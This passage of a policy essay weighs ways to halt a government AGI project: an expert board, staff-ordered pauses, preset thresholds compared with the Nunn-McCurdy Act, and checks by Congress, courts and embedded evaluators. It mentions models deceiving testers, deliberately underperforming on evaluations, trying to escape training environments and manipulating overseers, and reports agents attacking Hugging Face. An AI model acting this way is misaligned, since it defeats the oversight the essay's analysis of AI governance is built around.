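Even so, a board whose members the president can dismiss would still have some power. Under the checkpoint system, the project needs votes in favour before it can proceed, and dismissing members does not add any. The Congressional Research Service lists several tools that Congress appears to have kept, including quorum rules, supermajority votes and Senate confirmation of new members. If the law required a quorum and the president dismissed most of the board, the project could not proceed until the Senate confirmed replacements, unlike work at the weapons sites, which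 continues even when the board is empty. The law would have to define the supermajority as a share of all seats, including vacant ones. Otherwise, the president could dismiss only the dissenters and let the rest approve the run.

Congress could also tie the project's powers to the board's independence. When courts strike down a law's limits on removing officials, they usually leave the rest of the law in place, though Mondaq's *The Supreme Court Kicks Humphrey's To The Curb At End Of Term* notes that this remains unsettled for some agencies. A new law could bar the project from training large models if a court strikes down the board members' protection from removal, which would give a president a reason not to challenge that protection.

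None of this would stop a president from pressing members before they vote. The National Law Review observes that presidents can now direct the heads of independent agencies and remove those who refuse. It also doubts whether limits on how many members can come from one party will survive. Hastings-Woodhouse's model for appointments includes such a limit. With a friendly Senate, a president could in time fill the board with people who agree with the project's leaders. The veto would then only slow a determined president, which is still useful but less than its supporters want.

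### Who would qualify, and what they could judge

Nuclear engineers largely agree on who is an expert in reactor safety, but AI researchers have no such agreement about catastrophic risk. Hastings-Woodhouse warns against treating a good publication record in machine learning as a qualification for the board. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk, and those who knew them tended to see more danger. She would choose members for their knowledge of loss of control and serious misuse, and also consider people who test defence technology.

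Critics can object that this would fill the board with people who already want to stop. The survey does not refute them, because it does not show whether learning about the risks makes researchers worried or worried researchers are more likely to read about them. A sensible response is to appoint both specialists in AI risk and people who have judged safety cases in other industries and have no fixed view about AGI. Senate confirmation would also give sceptics a chance to oppose nominees they thought biased. The disagreement would continue inside the board, and the supermajority rule would settle it in favour of caution. Whether that is a reason to support the rule depends on whether one fears a catastrophe more than a delay that could lose the race.

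Members might also come to share the views of the project's staff, because the project would employ many of the best researchers and the board would depend on them for explanations. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting from independent groups such as METR, but AI companies have commissioned METR to evaluate their models, so even these groups have ties to the people they would judge. Her main defences are the board's direct access to staff and data, the separate risk-monitoring team, and an internal audit team that would look for weaknesses in the project's safety work. The supermajority also helps, because project leaders would have to win over most of the board. Roberts argues that agencies protected from the president often become more obedient to Congress, so an AGI board might try to please the committees that control its budget.

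The safety cases are a more serious problem, since Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full one for models much more advanced than today's. Reactor designers have long experience with pumps, valves and steel, but nobody has comparable experience with a model that may be hiding its abilities. A board that applied the standard strictly would have to refuse every large step, and Congress would in effect have ordered a halt without saying so. If the board relaxed the standard to let the project continue, the safety case could become a formality.

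Hastings-Woodhouse accepts the strict version and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. She notes that Anthropic said much the same in an earlier version of its safety policy, where it admitted that showing a model to be safe might require scientific breakthroughs. The board could also approve limited steps if a team makes a good case for them, such as letting a model write code on isolated computers with people checking its work. This answer is convincing for internal use, which the board can restrict to particular tasks. It helps less with a large training run, because much of the danger comes from abilities nobody can predict before the run begins.

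Technical and strategic judgement also overlap, as Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges. Board members may tolerate more risk because they worry about a rival, even if they try to set that worry aside. Her example is a model that produces forecasts for the government. The board could check whether the model tends to invent misleading predictions, but it could not say how adversaries would react to an America that relied on its forecasts.

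Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes between estimating risk and managing it, yet she asks a board of technical experts to do more than estimate. The board would set the limit on how much risk of catastrophe a country should accept, which is a value judgement. Members could hardly set that limit without considering what the country would gain by going ahead, much as the scientists who advised against the hydrogen bomb in 1949 went beyond technical questions. Supporters could answer by having Congress make the value judgement before a crisis, setting the acceptable level of risk in law and leaving the board to judge whether a project meets it. But when the estimates are as rough as Hastings-Woodhouse expects, members can often reach the answer they prefer by choosing one estimate over another.

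### The board in the invented case

The training run due in a week would be larger than any before it, so it would need the board's approval. The technical team would have to explain the signs that the current model deceives its testers. Those who wanted to go ahead would have to show that the run was safe, so the lack of proof would count against them instead of helping them, as it would under presidential control. The risk-monitoring team would give its own estimate of the chance that a larger model would deceive people more skilfully. The board would probably refuse unless the technical team had a good explanation.

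The model already in daily use poses a different problem, because the board must have approved it before the signs of deception appeared. Members could withdraw that approval, or limit the model to tasks where deception could do little harm. Either step is easy to reverse, so a simple majority might be enough.

The board would leave it to the president to deal with the rival's progress, and the president could use the delay to propose that the rival pause too. A president who thought the six-month lead mattered more than the board's doubts could not simply order the run to begin. Dismissing members and having the Senate confirm new ones might take months while the lead shrank, so such a president would have good reason to pressure the current members before they voted.

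## The case for staff stops and preset thresholds

An expert board votes at checkpoints, which may be months apart, and a president decides after a briefing. The engineers who monitor a training run could notice a problem at any hour. Supporters of staff stops want these engineers to be able to halt the run at once and explain why afterwards. They also want the project to write down, before it has any results, which findings will stop the work. People can agree on a limit more easily when no deadline is near and nobody has spent years on a model that might exceed it.

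Hastings-Woodhouse includes both ideas in her design for a centralised project, where they supplement the board.

### A pause that any technician can order

Under her procedure, any member of the technical staff, however junior, could halt a training run on suspecting an extreme and imminent danger. The model might be trying to break out of its training environment, for example, or becoming persuasive enough to manipulate the people who oversee it. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that pausing a single run is technically simple, and that getting permission is what would take time. She therefore reduces the permission needed to one person:

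1. The staff member asks a designated contact to pause the run, and the contact carries out the request. Senior staff take turns in this role. While on duty they have no dealings with the model, so it cannot talk them out of stopping it.
2. Within the hour, the staff member sends a written justification to the compliance and risk-monitoring teams.
3. If the threat seems credible, the matter goes to the board and a senior official in the executive branch within several more hours.
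4. If nobody has resolved the concern by then, the board decides whether to extend the pause or resume training.

The times are only examples of the principle that a longer pause needs more senior approval. A president who wanted to stop a run would have to go through the same contact. For security, the data centre would have no connection to outside networks, and so no remote off switch.

The argument for letting any staff member pause the project is that a needless pause delays work by an hour or so, while a missed danger might cause irreversible harm.

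Hastings-Woodhouse worries that a spy or an opponent of the project could use safety as a pretext for sabotage. One alternative she offers is to let staff only request a pause, which the compliance or risk-monitoring team would have to review quickly. Even a quick review might be too slow if a danger grows fast enough. Some researchers think an AI system might improve itself from roughly human level to far beyond it within hours or even minutes. She calls this speculative but says nobody has thoroughly refuted it, and concludes that the most cautious policy is to let all staff stop a run immediately. Requiring senior approval after the first hour would limit the damage a saboteur could do.

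That limit works for a single pause, but a saboteur could order another the next day. The project could require new evidence for each new pause. A saboteur with this much access could also do worse things than delay a training run, such as stealing the model, so the power to pause probably adds little to the danger from insiders.

A greater worry is that a pause might end too easily. Engineers who want to resume may look for a quick fix, and Hastings-Woodhouse warns that hasty attempts to patch bad behaviour can reinforce it. A team might train a model until it no longer shows signs of deception, when it has only learned to hide them better. The person who saw the danger is in charge for the first hour, but after that the outcome depends on the people who review the pause.

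### Line-stop cords and the right to refuse work

Factories already let ordinary workers stop production. At Toyota, anyone on the line who suspects a threat to a vehicle's quality or safety can pull a cord that stops the line while staff deal with the problem. Construction and manufacturing companies often have "stop-work authority" programmes, which let employees raise safety concerns and refuse hazardous work without fear of punishment. Airlines began training junior crew to challenge their captains after several fatal accidents in the 1970s.

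Hastings-Woodhouse calls such practices common and effective. Most of her evidence comes from aviation, where simulations and real accidents show that crashes often follow poor communication, particularly from junior to senior crew. This is a good reason to make it easier for junior staff to speak up, but weaker evidence for letting them stop the work themselves. She gives no figures on how often workers use their stop-work powers or how often they are right to do so. Such figures would be hard to interpret anyway, because a factory with few stops might be very safe or might have workers who are afraid to stop work.

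Toyota also has a commercial reason to want workers to use the cord, since a fault costs less to fix on the line than after the car has been sold. But the managers of an AGI project in a race might regard every stop as lost time. An engineer's evidence would also be less clear than a factory worker's badly fitted door. It might be a few odd passages in a model's reasoning that colleagues interpret differently.

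Under American law, employers may not punish workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury. The Supreme Court upheld this rule in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), a case about two maintenance workers who refused to step onto a suspended mesh screen after a colleague fell through it to his death. As Hastings-Woodhouse points out, the equivalent in an AGI project would let individual contractors refuse to do their own jobs, but would not let them stop the project. People would also disagree about what counts as a reasonable fear when the danger is a model's hidden aims. Staff will have the power to stop a run only if Congress or the project's own rules give it to them.

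### Fixing the limits in advance

A staff stop depends on someone noticing a danger and being brave enough to act. A preset threshold removes part of that burden, because that person only has to show that the model has crossed a limit everyone accepted beforehand.

The reporting threshold in Hastings-Woodhouse's design would be well below the stopping threshold. For example, the project might stop if a model could guide an amateur through designing and releasing a biological weapon, but require a report as soon as a model could help with a few of the harder steps. The gap would leave some room for a sudden jump in ability between tests.

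Frequent testing makes such jumps more likely to be noticed. AI companies' safety policies in 2025 set different testing intervals, measured in effective compute. OpenAI's called for tests each time it doubled, Anthropic's each time it grew fourfold and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold.

The thresholds were often vague. Anthropic had not yet defined the abilities that would put a model in its next safety level, although it expected to reach that level within two years. The company xAI had named the tests it would use, but not the scores that would trigger a response. A vague threshold loses most of its value because people end up arguing about what it means once they have a stake in the answer.

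A precise threshold is only as reliable as the test used to apply it. Many tests measure abilities far below the level that could cause a catastrophe, so passing them is weak evidence about the worst dangers. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes "limit evals", more demanding and expensive tests of whether a model could cause large-scale damage. These would also fail if a model recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.

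She thinks work on making models more capable should pause if it becomes clear that researchers cannot develop a reliable science of testing in time. This closes the gap in principle, but it brings back the problem thresholds were meant to solve, because someone has to judge when the tests have become too unreliable.

### When AI companies reached their own limits

AI companies have written thresholds for themselves, and in 2026 two companies had to decide how far to honour theirs. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In 2025, Hastings-Woodhouse noted that its policy already allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A new version of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported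 that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

OpenAI kept its preset threshold and acted on it before it was certain that a model had crossed it. Its safety policy has a "Critical" level for models with the most dangerous hacking abilities. On 7 August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached this level, and it paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was its first model at the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities. On 3 September, OpenAI began releasing a restricted version to selected customers.

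OpenAI's threshold changed what the company did. Uncertainty was enough to trigger it, and customers got a more limited model than they might have otherwise. But less than four weeks passed between the first warning and the release, and OpenAI, which wanted to sell the model, also judged whether its safeguards were good enough.

Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a government project would have an advantage because it could set one list of thresholds for all advanced AI development in the United States, and no domestic competitor would gain from ignoring them. But the project could easily adopt an exception like Anthropic's for a close race, with a foreign state in place of the rival company.

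### The Nunn-McCurdy law

The Defense Department has been subject to preset thresholds since 1982, when Congress passed the Nunn-McCurdy Act to control the cost of weapons. The law compares a programme's cost per unit, such as the cost of each aircraft, with both the original estimate and the current estimate, which the department may have revised.

| Rise over current estimate | Rise over original estimate | What follows |
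|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | The military's Joint Staff reviews some programmes, under an internal "trip wire" rule described in 2011 |
| 15% | 30% | The department must notify Congress of a "significant" breach |
| 25% | 50% | The programme has a "critical" breach and must end unless the defence secretary certifies it |

The trip wire works much as Hastings-Woodhouse wants a reporting threshold to work. The department introduced it to give managers time to correct a problem before the law applied. GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011) found that earlier warning was clearly needed, because nearly 40% of breaches came after the decision to begin production, when managers had fewer options.

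At first the law only required the department to report overruns, in the hope that bad publicity would make officials ask whether a weapon was still worth buying. Senator John Tower compared this to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*. In 2009 Congress made termination the default after a critical breach. To save a programme, the secretary must certify that it is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would do, that the new cost estimate is reasonable, that the programme matters more than those that will lose money to it, and that its managers can control further costs. The department must then restructure the programme and approve its current stage again.

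Few programmes have ended this way. GAO counted 74 breaches between 1997 and 2009, of which 39 were critical. The department declined to recertify only two programmes, a naval missile defence system and an armed reconnaissance helicopter. At least five others ended after a breach, but it was unclear whether the breach was the reason. For 2007 to 2015, the Congressional Research Service counted 24 critical breaches and named three programmes that ended after one, including the same helicopter. Only two of the three ended after termination became the default in 2009, so termination remained uncommon. The F-35 fighter continued after its breach even though its cost nearly doubled, according to *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*, a fact sheet from POGO, a group that campaigns against government waste.

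Breaches have become rarer. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) gives the department's count of 12 critical and 12 significant breaches in the ten years from 2012. The law may deter overruns, though the service's earlier report found that few analysts credited it with doing so. Tighter budgets, better estimates and fewer new programmes could also explain the decline.

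A low rate of termination doesn't prove that the law has failed, because a weapon can cost far more than planned and still be worth having. Some breaches are also false alarms. In 2010 the Army cut its order for Excalibur artillery shells from 30,000 to 6,264 because it needed fewer of them. The cost per shell nearly tripled because the same development costs were spread over fewer shells, but the programme's total cost fell by 36%.

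The law misses real problems too. GAO applied the same percentages to research and development costs alone and found nine more programmes that would have had a critical breach. Averages can also hide problems. The cost of each of the first two Ford-class aircraft carriers had risen by more than 20%, but the law measured the class as a whole, which had not breached. An AGI project could make the same mistake by averaging a model's test results when one of them is alarming.

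Managers have learned to stay under the thresholds. The department used to avoid breaches by revising the estimate against which the law measured costs, until Congress required costs to be measured against the original estimate as well. The new rule put 11 more programmes in breach. The manager of a Marine Corps helicopter programme reportedly said that the programme had cut its planned purchase from 105 aircraft to 58 to avoid a critical breach. People in an AGI project could similarly stay under a threshold by changing a test or splitting a large training run into several smaller ones.

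The process can also take as long as 255 days, from a manager's first suspicion of a critical breach to the secretary's certification. The law might not apply to a secret AGI project, because it excludes any "highly sensitive classified program" from its definition of a major programme.

### The Sentinel missile

The Air Force's new nuclear missile programme, Sentinel, recently crossed the highest threshold and was not cancelled. It is meant to replace the Minuteman III missiles, which are more than 50 years old, and involves rebuilding hundreds of silos and command centres. The original estimate was about $77.7 billion, according to Military Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026).

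On 18 January 2024, the Air Force told Congress that Sentinel had a critical breach. The review took almost six months. William LaPlante, the under secretary of defense for acquisition, then certified that the programme was essential to national security and that no cheaper alternative would meet the military's needs. The Department of Defense put the new cost at $140.9 billion, an increase of 81%. LaPlante said officials knew the costs but also the risks of not modernising the nuclear force.

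LaPlante led the review and was also responsible for approving Sentinel's progress from one stage to the next. Nobody outside the department had to agree with him, though that doesn't mean he judged the programme unfairly. The reviewers also largely assumed that the missile was needed. Representative John Garamendi, a critic of the programme, complained that the review had not examined whether the country still needed as many land-based missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review*.

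After the breach, LaPlante withdrew Sentinel's approval for engineering development and ordered the Air Force to restructure the programme. GAO auditors later said this gave the Air Force a chance to correct problems with the launch facilities' design and the missile's requirements, according to Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (2026). But the U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence* (2026) shows that technical work on the missile and its command systems continued throughout the restructuring. The Air Force expected a new approval by the end of 2026, nearly three years after the breach. The new cost figures were still not ready that September, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*.

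A threshold that a sponsor can waive forces the sponsor to explain itself and may improve the programme, but it rarely ends something the sponsor wants. This may be a fair compromise for a weapon that costs too much. It would be much less useful for a dangerous model if training continued during the review, because the harm could happen before officials finished.

The grounds for certification would not work for an AGI project either. A government that had started one to win a race could easily certify that it was essential to national security, and that argument would look stronger the more powerful the model was. A better rule would stop the work until someone other than the project's sponsor had accepted new evidence that the danger is smaller than it seemed.

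Some form of waiver is still necessary. Tests can be wrong, as the Excalibur case suggests, and a threshold that nobody could lift might end a useful project because of a badly designed test. Hastings-Woodhouse would let the board decide whether to waive a threshold.

### Staff and thresholds in the invented case

The new training run is a week away, so the technicians who suspect deception have no run to pause. They could wait and stop it within minutes of its start, but colleagues who interpret the signs differently might persuade the reviewers to resume it the same day. The current model is more urgent because staff are already using it. Hastings-Woodhouse describes her procedure in terms of training runs, so the project would have to extend it to let technicians take a working model out of use.

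Thresholds could do more, if the project had chosen them well. If its list of reportable abilities included deceiving testers, staff would have to report the signs to the board and the executive branch, whether or not the director thought them important. Whether the run also stopped would depend on the rule's wording. The signs are not proof of deception, so a rule that required proof would let the run go ahead, but one that applied whenever the project could not rule out deception would block it, much as OpenAI restricted work on Astra before it was sure what the model could do.

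The director might then ask for a waiver. If the president could grant one by certifying that the run was essential to national security, the reason given would be that the rival was six months behind. If a waiver instead required new safety evidence, the run would have to wait until the monitoring team found out why the model behaved as it did.

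## The case for checks by Congress, courts and inspectors

Presidents who waive a threshold for a project they launched are judging their own case. The executive branch would choose the project's goals, employ its staff, decide which evidence to classify and take credit for its success. Supporters of outside checks argue that nobody in that position should be the only judge of whether the work is too dangerous to continue. An expert board within the executive branch only partly solves this problem, because the president can probably dismiss its members.

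Members of Congress and federal judges do not need the president's goodwill to keep their jobs. They are useful because the project's leaders would have to justify themselves to people they cannot dismiss, even if those people understand AI no better than the project's staff do. But only Congress and the courts can stop anything. Inspectors, whistleblowers and the few members of Congress who receive secret briefings can only alert someone else.

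### Control of the money

Under the Constitution, the government may spend only money that Congress has appropriated. Congress can therefore end a whole project or forbid one activity, such as training a model above a certain size. Officials who deliberately spend money against such a ban commit a crime under the Antideficiency Act.

Congress can refuse new money much more easily than it can take back money it has already approved. Taking money back requires a new law, which the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. New funding needs the agreement of both chambers, so either can block it alone. But most budgets are annual, and military research money stays available for two years, so a project could finish several training runs before the money ran out.

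Work may also continue when funding lapses. During one lapse, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced on its *Resident Inspector* page that normal operations had ceased, but critical safety work and "essential progress" on activities named in an executive order would continue. A president might try to put an AGI project in the same category.

### Halting a project that Congress has funded

Congress's control of money can also make it harder for a president to halt a project. In the early 1970s President Nixon refused to spend billions of dollars that Congress had approved, and Congress responded with the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. Under the Act, a president who wants to cancel spending must ask Congress and may withhold the money for 45 days of congressional session. If Congress has not agreed by then, the president must release the money. A president may delay spending within the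 fiscal year to prepare for contingencies, to save money through efficiency, or where another law specifically allows it, but not because of disagreement with the programme's purpose.

A project can sometimes stop a training run without withholding money. If Congress had funded "AI research" in general, the project could move its staff and chips to safety work and still spend the money on schedule. A conflict becomes likely when the money goes unspent or Congress has paid for a particular run.

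| President's order | Effect on the money | Likely position under spending law |
|---|---|---|
| A pause to investigate deception, then resume | The project spends it somewhat later | Probably lawful |
| A halt with no end date | It sits unused and may expire | Unlawful after 45 days of session unless Congress agrees to cancel it |
| A pivot to verifying limits on AI | The project spends it on different work | Depends on how broadly Congress worded the appropriation |

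The pause is probably lawful because GAO, which also monitors compliance with the Act, accepts delays while an agency is genuinely trying to carry out a programme. It does not accept delays that serve the president's own policy. In 2019 the White House budget office withheld about $214 million in military aid to Ukraine. GAO found that this broke the law, but it announced the finding in January 2020, four months after the White House had released the money.

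The head of GAO can sue to release withheld money, but has done so only once, in 1975. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration keep about $4 billion in foreign aid frozen, in a preliminary order suggesting that private groups probably cannot sue under the Act. A president who saw a danger could therefore halt a project first and argue about the law later. Congress could remove the legal doubt by listing a safety halt as a permitted reason for delay in the project's funding law. Without such a clause, the Act favours continuing whatever Congress chose to fund, even an AI race.

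### Total Information Awareness

Congress has stopped a secretive technology programme before by cutting off its funding. In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began Total Information Awareness to search huge collections of records, such as travel bookings and card payments, for signs of terrorist plots. John Poindexter, a former national security adviser, ran it. After a public outcry, Congress demanded a report in February 2003 and forbade the use of the system on Americans without its approval. That September it banned spending on the programme, and the DARPA office responsible for it closed.

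The same law exempted counterterrorism analysis tools described in a classified annex, but allowed their use only for military operations abroad or for foreign intelligence work conducted overseas or aimed at people who were not US citizens. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in National Journal that two main parts of the programme had moved to a research office at National Security Agency (NSA) headquarters. The prototype system became "Basketball", and a project on software for analysts became "Topsail".

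Congress ended the public Total Information Awareness programme, its office and its plan for one system to search Americans' records, but much of the research continued elsewhere with money Congress had approved in secret. The NSA's mass collection of phone records, which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013, began in 2001, before Total Information Awareness existed, although people sometimes describe the two as the same programme.

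An AGI project could survive a ban in the same way, by moving its work to another agency under a new name. Congress could make this harder by banning an activity across the whole government, such as training runs above a set size, and allowing no secret exceptions.

### Notice to a few members of Congress

By law the president must keep the intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities. For the most sensitive covert operations, the president can limit notice to eight people: the party leaders in each chamber and the senior members of both parties on the two intelligence committees. The Pentagon may not begin a new special access programme, its most secret kind, until 30 days after the defence committees receive notice, but the defence secretary can restrict sensitive details to each committee's chair and its senior member from the other party.

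Members who receive notice cannot veto a programme, but they can object to the president, ask for changes or try to cut the money. The 30-day wait gives them time to do this before the programme starts. But secrecy weakens their oversight. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, wrote to Vice President Cheney about a secret surveillance programme. He said the briefing had reminded him of Total Information Awareness, and that he could not evaluate the programme without being allowed to consult his staff or a lawyer. The programme continued after he sent the letter.

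### Inspectors general and whistleblowers

Most large agencies have an inspector general, who investigates waste and misconduct and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. Inspectors general can demand documents but cannot order a programme to stop. If one reports a serious and flagrant problem, the agency's head must send the report to Congress within seven days. Ordinary investigations take much longer. The Pentagon's inspector general did not criticise DARPA's handling of privacy in Total Information Awareness until December 2003, after Congress had ended the programme.

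The defence secretary can block an inquiry by the department's inspector general if it involves intelligence or other sensitive matters, but must explain the decision to Congress. The president can also dismiss inspectors general. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

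An inspector general often depends on staff to say where to look. Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish staff for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, but the main laws exclude the intelligence agencies, whose staff have a separate procedure for reporting an "urgent concern". The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible, and the agency's head then has seven days to send it to Congress. In 2019 a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine took more than six weeks to reach Congress because the acting intelligence director at first withheld it. The procedure also excludes differences of opinion about policy, and a project's leaders could describe a dispute over acceptable risk as a policy disagreement.

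Hastings-Woodhouse wants stronger whistleblower protection for staff of a centralised AGI project. A 2013 defence law protects contractors' employees who disclose a "substantial and specific danger", but such a danger is hard to show when the evidence is a few odd answers from a model. She suggests also protecting staff who reasonably believe that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely, and would consider extending whistleblower law to the project's internal dissent channels.

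### Court orders

A judge can stop government action within days. On 8 April 1952, President Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. A judge blocked the seizure three weeks later, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision on 2 June, less than two months after the order. The owners of a nationalised AI company could bring a similar case, but it would be about their property, not the safety of a model.

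To stop an unsafe training run in court, someone would have to know about it, show that it threatened them personally and identify a law that it broke. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to secret surveillance because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not prove that the government was watching them. The government can also withhold evidence by claiming it is a state secret. Environmental groups won limits on the Navy's sonar exercises to protect whales, but the Supreme Court lifted the disputed limits in 2008, largely because it deferred to the Navy's view of what its training required.

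A state would have much more trouble suing a secret federal project than suing a company. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In one of them, in July, OpenAI's own agents, or AI systems that act on their own, attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Courts would be most useful if Congress first passed a law with clear conditions, such as a required safety case, so that judges would not have to decide for themselves how dangerous a model is.

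### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have recently begun to let outsiders observe their work from the inside. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to its employees'. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks.

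Anthropic announced the first such arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

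OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* is more limited. Transluce, one of the four assessors, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not employee-like. Its staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, which can delay a release.

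Another assessor, Apollo Research, has six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models are secretly working against their developers. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the four groups were good choices but that the terms did not meet Altman's promise.

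Nuclear plants have had inspectors on site since the 1970s, and each now has at least two full-time resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Under a regulation published by FindLaw, the plant must give them "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". The evaluators at Anthropic have fairly similar access, but only because Anthropic agreed to it, whereas a plant's owner cannot choose its inspectors or negotiate what they may see.

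Neither resident inspectors nor evaluators can normally shut anything down themselves. Inspectors report their findings to the plant's managers, but the NRC can then demand immediate action, including a shutdown. No agency with that power backs the evaluators. They can embarrass a company or persuade its board, and Amodei says his plan does not mean halting training.

Evaluators in a secret government project would have even less power. They would need security clearances, which the executive branch grants and can withdraw, and they could not publish what they found. Congress could employ them itself and give them a legal right of access, as it has done for GAO's auditors. They could then report to the committees that control the project's money.

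### Bills and the new Congress

In September 2026, before the November elections, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most far-reaching bill on stopping AI development, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would pause all development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, "advanced" generally means trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. The department could also order dangerous systems disconnected from the internet or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

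This would be a real power to stop AI, but it would belong to a cabinet secretary whom the president could dismiss. The initial pause would be harder to evade because it would be written into the law. Congress would also have to state clearly that the law applied to the government's own projects, since courts often assume that general rules for people and companies do not bind the government.

The current policy, Executive Order 14409, includes measures on national security risks but rules out mandatory licences for new models, The Standard reports. If a government test revealed a danger, officials would have no licence to refuse. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) suggested a law that would require embedded evaluators and set speed limits on AI that improves itself. He still opposes a general pause.

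Democrats will take control of both chambers in January, according to The Straits Times' *Democrats seize Congress in sweeping midterm repudiation of Trump*. They can then hold hearings, demand documents, block nominees and withhold funding. But they cannot create a new power to stop AI without Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and he has threatened to veto bills he considers "insane". Sanders' bill will lapse when the current Congress ends, but he plans to revive it in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

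### Speed, expertise, leaks and party loyalty

Critics' most obvious objection is that these checks are too slow for a project that might change every week. A waiting period like the 30-day rule for special access programmes could address this. If the law makes the project wait after giving notice, Congress does not have to act quickly to prevent a dangerous step. But the wait would delay every large step by a month, including the safe ones, so the rule should apply only to steps that would be hard to reverse.

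Few members of Congress could judge a safety case, and Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Outside experts also need time and access. After the Hugging Face attack, a team including METR staff spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of its analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The solution is to employ more experts and give them access earlier. Members could then focus on whether the project's leaders had answered their own monitoring team's doubts, which takes less technical knowledge than judging the model.

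Every extra person who knows a secret might leak it, but secrets can leak from the executive branch too. The physicist Klaus Fuchs spied for the Soviet Union from inside the Manhattan Project. From 1946 to 1977, an 18-member joint committee of Congress oversaw nuclear weapons and had a legal right to full information. Congress can therefore oversee a secret weapons programme without limiting knowledge of it to eight people. But critics said the committee became a champion of nuclear power, and an AI committee might become just as attached to its project.

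Party loyalty is harder to deal with. The outgoing Republican Congress rarely restrained Trump, and an opposition Congress might obstruct a sound project to hurt the president. Members do sometimes act against their own side, as when a Republican Congress ended Total Information Awareness under a Republican president in 2003. But that programme was public and unpopular, while a secret AGI project presented as a race against China might have support from both parties. Congress would then be no more willing to stop it than the president.

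### Outside checks in the invented case

Under existing law, outside checks would probably not prevent a training run due to start in a week. A worried engineer could complain to an inspector general, but the urgent-concern procedure allows three weeks for the complaint to reach Congress. A few senior members might hear about it sooner and call the president, who could ignore them. The project would already have its money, and nobody with grounds to sue would know about the run.

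The outcome could be different if Congress had already attached a condition to the funding. The law could forbid any run above a certain size until 30 days after the defence and intelligence committees received the monitoring team's own report, including any disagreement within the team. Starting next week would then be illegal, and officials who knowingly paid for the run would risk prosecution. The condition could also require notice before staff used a new model in their daily work, and again if they found signs that it deceived its testers.

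The committees would still have only a month to decide what to do. They would need a new law to extend the wait, but they could question the monitoring team and threaten to refuse the next budget. If they supported the race, the run would begin on the thirty-first day.

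## The case against relying on one government to stop itself

Some writers argue that a government racing to build AGI is a poor judge of when to stop, because it weighs the danger of its own system against the danger of losing the race. Giving Congress a month's notice does little good if Congress also wants to win. These writers conclude that other countries need to hold part of the power to stop a project.

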